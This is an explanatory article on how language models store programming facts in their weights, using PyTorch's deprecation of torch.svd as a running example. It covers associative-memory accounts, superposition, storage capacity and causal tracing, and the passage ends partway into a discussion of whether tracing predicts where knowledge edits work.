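# Why the programming knowledge inside language models is hard to inspect, extract and trace

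## How does knowledge in a model differ from knowledge in a written source?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies and research groups train these models on large amounts of writing, including public source code, and programmers use them to write, explain and repair software. This work requires many small facts, such as what a programming language allows, which functions a library offers, what order their inputs go in, and which functions are no longer used and what replaced them. Researchers use the term *parametric knowledge*, meaning knowledge in the weights, for whatever a model can use correctly when the prompt does not supply it.

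Programmers can find the same facts in documentation, source repositories and public answers on sites such as Stack Overflow. They can search these sources, see who made a statement and when, and compare versions. They can't do any of this for an individual fact in a model's weights, even in cases where the model's answer is right and the documentation is wrong.

### How a model comes to hold facts

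A model receives and produces text as *tokens*, short pieces that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Training adjusts the model's *weights*, usually billions of numbers, which then stay fixed while people use the model. When a prompt arrives, the program turns its tokens into lists of numbers and passes these through a stack of *layers*, each of which does arithmetic on them with its own weights. The intermediate results are called *activations* and exist only for that input. The last layer produces a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

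During *next-token training*, the model assigns probabilities to the next token in text whose real continuation is known, and the training program shifts the weights very slightly to make the real token more probable. No step files a fact under a heading. If thousands of programs in the training text follow `U, S, V =` with `torch.svd(`, the weights gradually shift to make that continuation more probable, and this shift is the model's only record of the pattern. Developers usually then train the model further on instructions and on tasks with checkable answers, which changes the same weights.

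The *training cutoff* is the date at which collection of the training text stops. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the dates for three small code models. DeepSeek-Coder appeared in June 2024, but its 2 trillion training tokens date from before February 2023. Qwen2.5-Coder learned from 5.5 trillion tokens that date from before February 2024. The version in the study has about 3 billion weights, or more than 1,800 tokens of text for every weight. At that ratio, the weights cannot store the whole text verbatim, and each weight contributes to many facts at once.

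Software keeps changing after a model's training cutoff. PyTorch, a widely used Python library for machine learning, went from quarterly releases to one every two months in 2026. At that pace, a model with a year-old cutoff predates about six releases.

### The example: `torch.svd`

A library's *API* (application programming interface) is the set of named functions it offers programmers, including the inputs each one takes and the results it returns. A function's *signature* is its name and its arguments (the inputs), with their order and default values. Maintainers *deprecate* a function when they mark it for removal but leave it in the library for now, usually naming a replacement.

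PyTorch deprecated `torch.svd` in favour of `torch.linalg.svd`. Both compute the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix $A$, a rectangular table of numbers, into three factors:

$$A = U \,\mathrm{diag}(S)\, V^{H}$$

$S$ is a list of non-negative numbers in descending order, and $U$ and $V$ are matrices whose columns are at right angles to one another. The raised $H$ marks the conjugate transpose, which swaps the rows and columns of $V$. If the entries are complex numbers, it also reverses the sign of their imaginary parts.

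The functions differ in more than their names, as PyTorch's *torch.svd* page in the documentation explains. The old one returns $V$. The new one returns $V^{H}$, under the label `Vh`. The old argument `some` also means the opposite of the new argument `full_matrices`, and because both default to True, the two functions behave in opposite ways when the programmer sets neither. Given a matrix of 5 rows and 3 columns, `torch.svd` produces a $U$ with 3 columns and `torch.linalg.svd` a $U$ with 5. The page therefore supplies a conversion:

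```
U, S, Vh = torch.linalg.svd(A, full_matrices=not some)
V = Vh.mH
```

Suppose a programmer changes only the name. With the 5-by-3 matrix, multiplying the three factors back together causes an error because their sizes no longer match. With a square matrix, the sizes match and the program finishes, but the result is usually wrong. Using the replacement correctly requires knowledge of the name, the argument, the default and the form of the result, and a person or a model can have some of this knowledge without the rest.

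The replacement, *torch.linalg.svd*, has also changed. An earlier version of its PyTorch page gives a signature with no `driver` argument. A PyTorch page from a later version describes this argument, which lets the programmer choose between algorithms that trade accuracy against speed.

### Looking it up and asking a model

A developer who inherits a program full of calls to `torch.svd` can find the warning and the conversion on one page of the documentation. PyTorch keeps the pages for old releases online, so the developer can also see roughly when the warning was added. The *torch.svd* page for version 1.8.0 already has a shorter warning, without the conversion code. Comparing pages also reveals changes as small as a single note about the routines that older graphics software used, which is the only difference between the page for 2.13 and the one for the release just before it.

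Release notes are another written source, and PyTorch's notes for version 1.9 have separate headings for deprecations and for changes that break existing programs. PyTorch (2021) announced that version on 15 June 2021. The release had more than 3,400 commits (individual recorded changes to the code), and its highlights included `torch.linalg`. For version 2.15, on 28 October 2026, PyTorch (2026) counted 3,117 commits by 583 contributors since the previous release and linked to the full notes.

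The repository history provides more detail than the notes. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, with a summary and discussion attached. PyTorch's *Deprecate in docs torch.svd and change svd -> linalg_svd (#57981)* added the upgrade guide. It credits the instructions to a contributor, Lezcano, links to the issue that contains them and names the reviewer. It also records that one internal function kept using the old call because the new one made an automated build fail. Few developers will ever need that last detail, but they can find it using the pull request's number.

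A developer may let a language model complete a line of code without asking it a question. To test this situation, Lin and colleagues gathered real functions from GitHub that call the newer API, cut each one off just before the call, and had the models complete it three times. One function, `svd_basis`, starts by subtracting a centre from a set of points, and the model continued it with the deprecated `torch.svd` every time. Lin and colleagues kept only prompts on which a model produced the deprecated function in all three attempts, so the example shows that this happens but not how often.

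The training cutoff does not explain this, because PyTorch's warning dates from 2021 and the earliest cutoff among the three models is February 2023. A likelier cause is that the training text contained both old and new code. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem, in which training compresses code and documentation from many library versions into one set of weights with no explicit mechanism to keep the versions apart, so models write calls that belong to the wrong version.

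Those code models were small and date from 2024. A current model may well give the right function and conversion when asked directly, but it generates any version number or link in its reply token by token, like the rest, unless it ran a search first. Many models now work as agents that can open documentation or inspect an installed library, but Cipollone and colleagues point out that an agent does so only when it detects a gap in its knowledge. An outdated function that still exists runs normally, so nothing prompts the agent to check.

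| | Documentation, repository or public answer | Weights of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Address | A page, a line or a commit number | Every weight has a position in a file, but no labelled position holds `torch.svd` |
| Date | Each commit and each answer carries its own | One cutoff for the training text as a whole |
| Version | Separate pages for separate releases of the library | The model has a version number; its facts come from many library versions |
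| Author | The contributor, and often the reviewer | The organisation that trained the model, and nobody for a single fact |
| Licence | The repository or site states one | At most one for the whole model, with no link from a piece of output to the terms of its source |
| Complete listing | An index of documented functions, with some gaps | None |
| Correction | Someone changes the entry, and the history keeps the old wording | Retraining, or experimental edits that may disturb other knowledge |

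A model has a maker, a version, a training-data cutoff and often a licence. These details describe the model as a whole, so they are little help in tracing a particular piece of its knowledge to an author and a date.

Library maintainers publish a machine-readable list of public functions alongside their online documentation, and a short program can print every function in an installed package with its signature. Cipollone and colleagues used both methods on 29 versions of PyTorch and two other Python libraries, NumPy and SciPy, to determine which functions existed when. Depending on the library, 33 to 71 per cent of the functions they tracked had appeared, gone out of use or changed signature within the period. No comparable command prints the knowledge of PyTorch in a model. A researcher can ask the model questions, but needs another source to decide what to ask.

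### Where written sources fail

The inventories are also incomplete. `torch.Size`, the type PyTorch uses to report the dimensions of its data, was part of the public API from the earliest releases, but Cipollone and colleagues found that it did not appear in the official documentation until version 2.4, in July 2024. For years, a developer who trusted the index would have concluded that the type was not in the API. Models could still learn about it from other sources. All three code models above have cutoffs before July 2024, so whatever they learned about `torch.Size` came from somewhere other than its official entry, most likely from programs that used it.

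The same team compared the documentation with the installed packages for each function and version. In 3.4 per cent of cases, the two disagreed so badly that the team made no judgement. The figure was under 1 per cent for SciPy and about 5 per cent for PyTorch. These shares are small, but PyTorch is heavily used.

PyTorch's decomposition functions have also had errors. In version 1.7, `torch.svd` began to accept complex numbers, which the documentation did not mention, and for these inputs it returned the complex conjugate of the correct $V$. The fix, PyTorch's *Make torch.svd return V, not V.conj() for complex inputs (#51012)*, carries a warning that it will "silently break all users of torch.svd() with complex inputs". In another case, the documentation for `torch.linalg.svd` correctly gave the label `Vh` for one of the results, but the code used `V`. PyTorch's *Change name for namedtuple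 return of torch.linalg.svd (#57181)* changed the code to match the documentation, without a deprecation period because the module was still in beta.

Deprecation can also be easy to miss. When PyTorch deprecated a neighbouring function, `torch.lstsq`, it added a warning that prints at the first call (*Deprecate torch.lstsq (#57743)*). For `torch.svd`, the only notice described in the pull request is a note in the documentation, which a developer whose program keeps working has little reason to read. Removal is much harder to overlook. In PyTorch's source file *_linalg_utils.py*, the old `matrix_rank` function only raises an error, which names its replacement and the renamed argument.

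Public answers age worst. A reply that recommended `torch.svd` in 2019 was correct when written, and it may still be marked as accepted and appear at the top of a search today. In *LLMs and Stack Overflow discussions*, Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh (2025) note the risk that errors spread on such sites, and they measured a marked fall in posts, answers and comments after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Some topics, including certain frameworks and libraries, showed no significant decline at first, but a year later the decline was general. With fewer active users, there are presumably fewer people to flag outdated replies. Da Silva and colleagues add that the decline also leaves less new material for training later models.

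Written sources can be wrong too, but a reader can do more about their mistakes. An outsider can find the mislabelled `V`, the wrong conjugate and the late entry for `torch.Size`, date each one and check it against the code. If a model has the same mistake in its weights, it shows only in what the model writes, and only to someone who already has reason to doubt it.

### Three separate questions

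People who want to look inside a model's knowledge of code may want any of three things. One is to find out what the model knows, such as whether it will write `torch.linalg.svd`, set `full_matrices` correctly and treat the result as `Vh`. Testing the model's outputs can partly answer this, but only for the prompts someone thought to try.

Another question is where that knowledge sits, meaning which weights and activations lead the model to one function name and not the other. Answering it requires access to the model's internals. Someone can know exactly what a model writes about `torch.svd` without knowing which layers are responsible.

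The last question is *which source the knowledge came from*. It could be PyTorch's own page, an old answer on Stack Overflow, or thousands of programs. Answering the question requires the training text or a good substitute. Finding the right weights isn't enough, because a weight contains no record of the documents that changed it. Finding PyTorch's page in the training text isn't enough either, because the model might have given the same answer without it. How far an outsider can get with any of the three questions depends on how much of the model its maker has released.

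## How does training store facts about code in the weights?

Researchers understand fairly well how the many small weight changes made during next-token training can together store facts that a model can later recall. But most of their evidence comes from small models and invented facts, and very little comes from code.

### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Almost all large language models are *transformers*, whose layers each have two parts. *Attention* carries information from one token position to another, so the position after `torch.` can use information from an `import` line far above it. The *feed-forward layer* then processes each position separately. In the standard design, with $d$ numbers per position, attention uses about $4d^2$ weights and the feed-forward layer about $8d^2$, or two-thirds of the layer's weights. *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models* (2024)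 gives the same share for a typical code model.

The best-known account of what those weights do comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They write the layer as

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^{\top})\,V$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers for one position, and $K$ and $V$ are matrices of weights with the same number of rows. The layer takes the dot product of $x$ with each row of $K$, which means it multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. A dot product is large when the two lists point in a similar direction. The function $f$ replaces negative results with zero. The layer then multiplies each row of $V$ by the matching result and adds these rows together.

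A row of $K$ therefore works as a *key* that detects a pattern in the text so far, and the corresponding row of $V$ works as a *value* that makes certain next tokens more likely. A key and its value form one *neuron*. For example, a code model could have a key that matches text ending in `U, S, V = torch.` and a value that favours `svd`.

To find out what real keys detect, Geva and colleagues used a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 keys in each layer. They picked 160 keys at random and, for each one, found the 25 training passages that activated it most strongly. Graduate students looked for patterns in these passages and found at least one for every key, with an average of 3.6. For one key, nearly all the passages ended in the word "press", and a few were also about the news media. Keys in the lower layers mostly detected wording, while keys in the upper layers more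 often detected topics.

The values were harder to read. In the upper layers, a value's most favoured token matched the token that actually followed its key's top passage in up to 3.5 per cent of cases. That is far above the 0.0004 per cent expected from random choice, but most values still had no obvious meaning. In the lower ten layers, the match rate was close to zero.

A layer also rarely depended on one neuron. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the layer's 4,096 neurons, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's preferred token was not the first choice of any single value. The exceptions were often very common words or very short inputs. Even in this orderly account, most predictions come from a sum over hundreds of rows, so no single row can be identified as the source. Researchers still use the account. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable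 as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares it with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that researchers train separately to split activations into parts.

### How facts add up in one matrix

A simpler model, the *linear associative memory*, shows how training could write facts into such a layer. Each fact has a key vector $k_i$, which stands for the question, and a value vector $v_i$, which stands for the answer. (A vector is a list of numbers, seen as a direction in space.) The memory is a single matrix, the sum of all the facts:

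$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}$$

Each term $v_i k_i^{\top}$ is a complete matrix, in which every number of the value multiplies every number of the key. A fact therefore touches all of $W$, apart from places where its key or value has a zero. Multiplying $W$ by the key $k_j$ looks up fact $j$:

$$W k_j = v_j\,(k_j \cdot k_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} v_i\,(k_i \cdot k_j)$$

If the keys have length 1, the term before the plus sign is exactly $v_j$. The remaining sum is *interference*, which contains every other value in proportion to the overlap between its key and $k_j$. Interference vanishes if all the keys are at right angles to each other, but a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ such keys. It has room for vastly more keys that are *almost* at right angles, which cause a little interference. Some interference is tolerable because the output doesn't have to equal $v_j$ exactly. The right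 value only needs a larger dot product with the output than any other value has. The fact's *margin* is the difference between the right value's dot product and the largest one among the other values.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that when the keys and values are random, the number of facts this sum can hold is roughly proportional to $d^2$, the number of weights in the matrix. They also showed that one step of gradient descent, the training procedure that adjusts weights to reduce a model's error, produces exactly this sum on a simple objective.

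For the next-token objective that language models use, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, derive a similar rule. To a first approximation, one training step on a fact with key $k$ and answer $v_a$ adds

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(v_a - \bar v)\,k^{\top}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\bar v$ is the average of the vectors for all possible answers, weighted by the probabilities the model currently assigns them. When the model already gives the right answer a probability close to 1, $\bar v$ is almost equal to $v_a$, and the step changes very little.

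### Three facts in four numbers

A memory with two dimensions is small enough to work out by hand. Take these three facts:

$$k_1 = v_1 = (1, 0), \quad k_2 = v_2 = (0, 1), \quad k_3 = v_3 = (-0.6, -0.8)$$

Adding their matrices gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 1.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

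Reading with $k_1$ gives $(1.36, 0.48)$. The dot products of this output with the three values are 1.36, 0.48 and −1.20, so the memory correctly returns $v_1$, with a margin of 0.88. The other two facts also read back correctly. But no entry of $W$ is reserved for one fact. The 1.36 in the corner is the sum of 1 from fact 1 and 0.36 from fact 3, and the matrix stores only that sum.

Someone who has $W$ but not the keys can't even tell how many facts were stored in it. Storing just two facts can produce the same four numbers. One fact has key and value $(0.6, 0.8)$ and is written twice, and the other has key and value $(0.8, -0.6)$ and is written once.

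Now suppose the answer to fact 3 changes, as it does when a library renames a function, and the new value is $v_3 = (0.8, -0.6)$. The matrix becomes

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.52 & -0.64 \\ 0.36 & 1.48 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Key | Output before | Margin before | Output after | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | (1.36, 0.48) | 0.88 | (0.52, 0.36) | 0.16 |
| $k_2$ | (0.48, 1.64) | 1.16 | (−0.64, 1.48) | 2.12 |
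| $k_3$ | (−1.20, −1.60) | 3.20 | (0.20, −1.40) | 0.80 |

After the update, all three facts still read back correctly, but all four entries have changed. The margin of fact 1 has fallen from 0.88 to 0.16, even though its key and value are unchanged, because the overlap $k_3 \cdot k_1 = -0.6$ adds −0.6 times the value of fact 3 to every reading of fact 1. Fact 2 happens to gain from the change. Another small disturbance could make a reading of fact 1 return $v_2$.

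Kaplan and colleagues found the same effect in real models. They further trained Qwen 2.5, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on facts that assigned invented places to countries. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as `Loc_fcfb46ee`. The model learned both kinds completely. After a million facts with realistic names, its accuracy on real facts it had already known fell by 39 percentage points. After a million facts with random identifiers, it fell by at most 4 points. In another test, with 10,000 facts and four degrees of resemblance to real names, the loss grew with the resemblance, from 2.1 to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points.

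The formula predicts this order, though not the exact amounts. It may also apply to library functions. `torch.svd`, `torch.linalg.svd` and `numpy.linalg.svd` share most of their names and appear in similar programs, so their keys probably overlap a good deal. Kaplan and colleagues tested only places, so applying the formula to code is a guess.

In another test, the model learned 94 per cent of the new facts when only the feed-forward layers could change, and 1 per cent when only the attention weights could. This fits the view that training stores facts mainly in feed-forward layers.

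### Why one neuron can respond to unrelated things

The worked example fits three keys into two dimensions. This is an instance of *superposition*, in which a model represents more *features* than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this is Python" or "this variable is a matrix".

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in networks small enough to plot. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When all the features were usually present together, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

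If a network stores five features as the arms of a regular pentagon, each of length 1, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of about 0.31. When one feature is present, its two neighbours each read 0.31 instead of zero, and the other two read −0.81. The network can remove these false readings by subtracting a small amount and setting negative results to zero. But when two features that aren't neighbours are present, the absent feature between them reads 0.62, while the two present ones read only 0.19 each. The arrangement therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. Many facts about code meet this condition, since few programs mention both singular value decomposition and, say, time zones.

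The number of almost perpendicular directions rises exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a layer with a few thousand neurons could in principle represent far more features than it has neurons. When it does, the features can't each have their own neuron. Each feature is instead a direction across many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic*. It is hard to tell from its activity alone whether the model is processing a date or a line of Python.

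Superposition isn't the only possible cause of polysemantic neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that they also appear in models with spare capacity. For example, two features along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$ are at right angles, so they don't interfere, yet both neurons respond to both features. The survey adds that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was unclear how far their results carry over to real networks, and it still is. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats superposition in language models as a hypothesis.

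Some of the apparent mixing may also come from shared words. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that most of the neurons it examined that respond to "bank" as both a financial firm and the side of a river detect the word itself, whatever its meaning. A neuron that responds to every occurrence of `svd` could similarly appear to store several facts. None of these explanations means that a single neuron reliably identifies a single fact.

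### Layers that researchers build by hand

If feed-forward layers (also called MLPs) work as associative memories, it should be possible to set a layer's weights directly, without training. Nichani and colleagues gave such a design in 2024, but it needed many more weights than trained layers do. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, reduced the number by a factor of 5 to 150. In their design, one part of the layer turns each key into a short code for its value, and another part expands the code into a vector whose largest dot product is with that value.

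Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, found a simpler construction that is closer to the sum $W$. They fill the layer with random weights on the input side and then add up the facts on the output side. For random keys and values, they prove a lower limit on the smallest margin of any fact:

$$\text{smallest margin} \;\geq\; 1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{m d}}$$

$F$ is the number of facts, $m$ the number of neurons, $d$ the number of dimensions and $C$ a constant. The 1 is the signal from the fact itself, and the other term is the interference from the other facts. If the layer's size is fixed, each added fact slightly reduces the guaranteed margin of all the others.

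In practice, the margins must be well above zero. When Garcia and colleagues inserted fact-storing layers into a small transformer, layers with smaller margins failed inside the model even if they answered every question correctly on their own. They failed because attention supplies a slightly distorted key, mixed with traces of the surrounding text. Dugan and colleagues describe the same problem as a trade-off between how many facts a layer holds and how usable they are.

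The most efficient memories make this worse. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, worked out the largest number of facts $p$ that one $d \times d$ matrix can hold when keys and values are random. For large matrices, the limit is

$$\frac{p \log p}{d^2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

With $d = 1{,}024$ and natural logarithms, this comes to about 49,000 facts in just over a million weights, or one fact for every 21 weights. Matrices of realistic size hold somewhat more than the formula gives. Weights that reach this limit score each correct answer only just above its strongest rival, which simply adding up the facts doesn't achieve. Because these margins are so small, changing one fact can easily disrupt others.

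Successful constructions show that a layer *can* store facts this way, but not that trained models do. Garcia and colleagues come closer by proving that one can rewrite any feed-forward layer, trained or not, as an associative memory over a set of examples. But the proof works for any sufficiently varied set of inputs, so the rewriting doesn't reveal which facts training put into the layer.

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues offer a rival account, arguing that facts can be stored in the *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that a model learns for each token. A subject's embedding would be a sum of all its answers, one for each kind of question, and the feed-forward layer would only select the answer that the question calls for. To test this, they trained a one-layer transformer on random facts about 4,096 subjects, then froze the feed-forward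 layer and wrote new facts into the embeddings. The model answered many questions about the new facts correctly without further training. It couldn't have done so if the feed-forward layer had stored the old facts.

When the embeddings were too small for the facts, 78 to 84 per cent of the errors were answers to a different question about the right subject. A comparable error in code would be giving the default value of the wrong argument for the right function.

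Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for this structure in five real language models, with programming languages as one of five subject areas. They could often recover the answer to a question from the model's activations for its subject with a simple linear formula, most easily in layers 50% to 80% of the way through the model. This correlation doesn't prove that the models use the mechanism. Large models may well combine both methods. With either method, many facts share the same weights.

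### How much fits

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity with invented biographies. Each person had six randomly chosen attributes, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. Because the attributes were random, Allen-Zhu and Li knew exactly how many bits the collection contained and could calculate from a model's accuracy how many it must have stored. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times, usually in varied wording, stored about 2 bits per weight, compared with 1 bit after 100 exposures.

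Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. A model that has memorised a sequence can reproduce it from a much shorter description, so they measured memorisation by how much a trained model helped to compress its training sequences. As they increased the amount of data, the total memorised by GPT-style models levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

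For a model with 8 billion weights, the number of bits per weight is also the number of gigabytes, because a byte has 8 bits:

| Study | What the model stored | Bits per weight | Model with 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented facts, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 2 GB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented facts, 100 exposures | 1 | 1 GB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented facts, weights then rounded to 4 bits each | 0.7 | 0.7 GB |
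| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | 3.6 | 3.6 GB |

At the usual 16 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB, so even the highest figure is less than a quarter of its size. The largest model that Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion weights, so their figure for 8 billion is an extrapolation.

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Allen-Zhu and Li count facts that link a name to an attribute, which the model can use to answer questions, while Morris and colleagues count meaningless sequences that the model only has to reproduce. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two results as a range of 2 to 4 bits. Training also affects the estimate, as the gap between 100 and 1,000 exposures shows. Numerical precision matters less. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, moving from 16-bit to 32-bit weights raised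 the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier studies trained too briefly and tuned their training settings too little to find the real storage limit. They allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact and looked for the smallest one-layer transformer that could learn a given set of facts perfectly. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, in tests of up to 49,920 facts. However, their count of weights leaves out the embeddings, which grew with the number of facts in their tests, and Ravfogel and colleagues found that embeddings can store much of the information.

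All of these capacities are small compared with the training text. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-weight model whose training text took up about 7 terabytes, roughly 2,000 times their estimate of what such a model can memorise. When trained on real text, their models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full, then relied increasingly on general patterns.

The same capacities far exceed the space needed for the facts about one library. Ten thousand function signatures of 200 characters each take up 2 megabytes. If a model writes `torch.svd` when it should write `torch.linalg.svd`, the cause is therefore more likely to be infrequent mentions, overlapping keys or contradictory examples than lack of space.

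The form of the training text also affects whether a model can use what it has stored. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) tested this with a version of the Python library `cyclopts` newer than the models' training text. After training on three bare listings of each signature, a model with 4 billion weights had memorised the listings. But it was right only 2.7 per cent of the time when asked which argument came at a given position in a function.

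### Why versions and sources have no field of their own

Unlike a database of library functions, the rule for a training step has no place to record a function's version or source. It contains only a step size, an answer and a key, and the key comes only from the text before the answer. A version number can influence what the model learns if it appears in that text. Usually it doesn't, because programmers rarely note in a Python file which release of PyTorch they used. That information tends to be in a separate file or in the repository's history.

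Suppose 300 training programs contain the same text up to `torch.`, and 200 of them continue with `svd` and 100 with `linalg.svd`. Next-token training error is lowest when the model gives the old name a probability of two-thirds and the new name one-third. A program that always picks the most likely token will write the old name every time. The new name is in the weights too, but its later date gives it no advantage. Old functions have often had years longer to accumulate examples, and outdated programs stay online. This would explain the outdated `svd_basis` completions that Lin and colleagues found. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models used deprecated functions in 25 to 38 per cent of cases across eight Python libraries. That study attributed this to both outdated knowledge in the weights and the lack of current information when the models wrote the code.

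*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether models store old and new facts together. It used 8,746 cases in which one person had succeeded another in an official position, and four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. In some cases, a model gave the earlier office-holder by default even though other methods could extract the later one. Automatic methods for detecting such conflicts scored between 0.47 and 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

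Models do pick up indirect signs of when code was written. A program full of old function names probably makes another old name more likely, and one that already uses `torch.linalg` should make the new name more likely. But these associations don't form a reliable record of dates. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tried to infer a model's "current year" partly from whether it preferred the past or future tense next to a given date. For RedPajama-7B, whose training text ends in June 2023, three measures gave June 2019, 2021 and January 2023.

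Information about sources is lost in a similar way. If PyTorch's documentation and an anonymous blog contain the same line after the same text, either one would change a given set of weights in exactly the same way. Later training steps add to the same numbers, and you can't work out each source's contribution from the total, just as you can't work out the two parts of 1.36 in the worked example.

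Developers can label training text to help a model store useful facts. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful facts with seven times as much worthless text, which cut the models' capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20 when each fact appeared 100 times. When they added a special token to the start of every useful passage, much like a website's name, capacity fell by only a factor of 2. The models had learned to treat labelled text differently without being instructed to.

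*Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) gives every training document an identifier. A second stage of training then teaches the model to output the identifier of a supporting document along with its answer. The identifiers have to be in place during training. The model stores them in the same way as any other fact, so an identifier it produces is a prediction that someone still has to check against the document.

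## Can anyone find where a particular fact is stored?

Even when many facts share the same weights, recalling one of them could depend mainly on a few layers. *Localisation* means trying to identify which parts of a model store or compute a given fact. Outside researchers can generally do this only on models whose weights they can download. They can often show which layers matter when a model answers a particular prompt, but it is much harder to show that certain weights store the fact.

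### How causal tracing works

The best-known method, *causal tracing*, comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022). It runs one prompt many times and interferes with the activations. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the steps are:

1. Run the prompt normally, check that the model answers "Seattle", and save the activations at every layer and token position.
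2. Run it again, but add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model has now lost much of the information about the subject and will probably answer wrongly.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the saved activation at one layer and one token position. Let the rest of the computation continue from there.
4. Record how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers, then repeat step 3 for every other layer and position.

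The recovery is called the *indirect effect* of the restored activation:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle})$$

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the normal run and 0.001 in the noisy one. If restoring one activation raised it to 0.4, the indirect effect would be 0.399, or 43 per cent of what the noise removed. Researchers often restore five or ten neighbouring layers together, so the result points to a region of the model rather than an exact layer.

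Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of these points. Activations in the last layers, at the end of the prompt, also had a strong effect, as expected, because the model is about to produce its answer there.

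Meng and colleagues restored the contributions of each layer's two parts separately. At the end of the subject's name, restoring the feed-forward part recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6. In another test, they held the feed-forward layers at that position in their noisy state. Restoring an activation in the lowest layers then no longer helped, which means its effect had passed through the feed-forward layers above it.

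"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" used causal tracing to conclude that the middle feed-forward layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt. This is the origin of the common claim that middle feed-forward layers hold facts, and it agrees with the view of those layers as key-value memories. But causal tracing changes activations, not weights. It shows where information about a subject, such as the Space Needle, passes through the model during one run, and researchers must infer from this where the weights store it.

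The average pattern has held up fairly well. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same two places in four models, some of which fill in blanks in a text instead of writing from left to right.

The layer to which a fact is traced can depend on how the fact is worded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the location of the Eiffel Tower to layer 16 with the wording "is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a sentence about the city's most iconic structure, although the answer was Paris each time. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly traced formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule to earlier layers, and examples of its use to middle layers. If the same is true of code, a sentence about a function in PyTorch's documentation and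 a line that calls the function might be traced to different layers.

Restoring one component at a time can also miss facts that depend on several components together. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore searches for small sets of components. Ordinary causal tracing is the special case in which the set has only one component.

### Tracing does not predict where an edit works

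If tracing finds the place where a model stores a fact, changing the weights there should be the best way to change the fact. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, got right. They traced each fact, then used an editing method by Meng and colleagues to replace the right answer with a false one. They tried the edit at nine layers, one at a time, to see whether it worked best where tracing had found the strongest effect.

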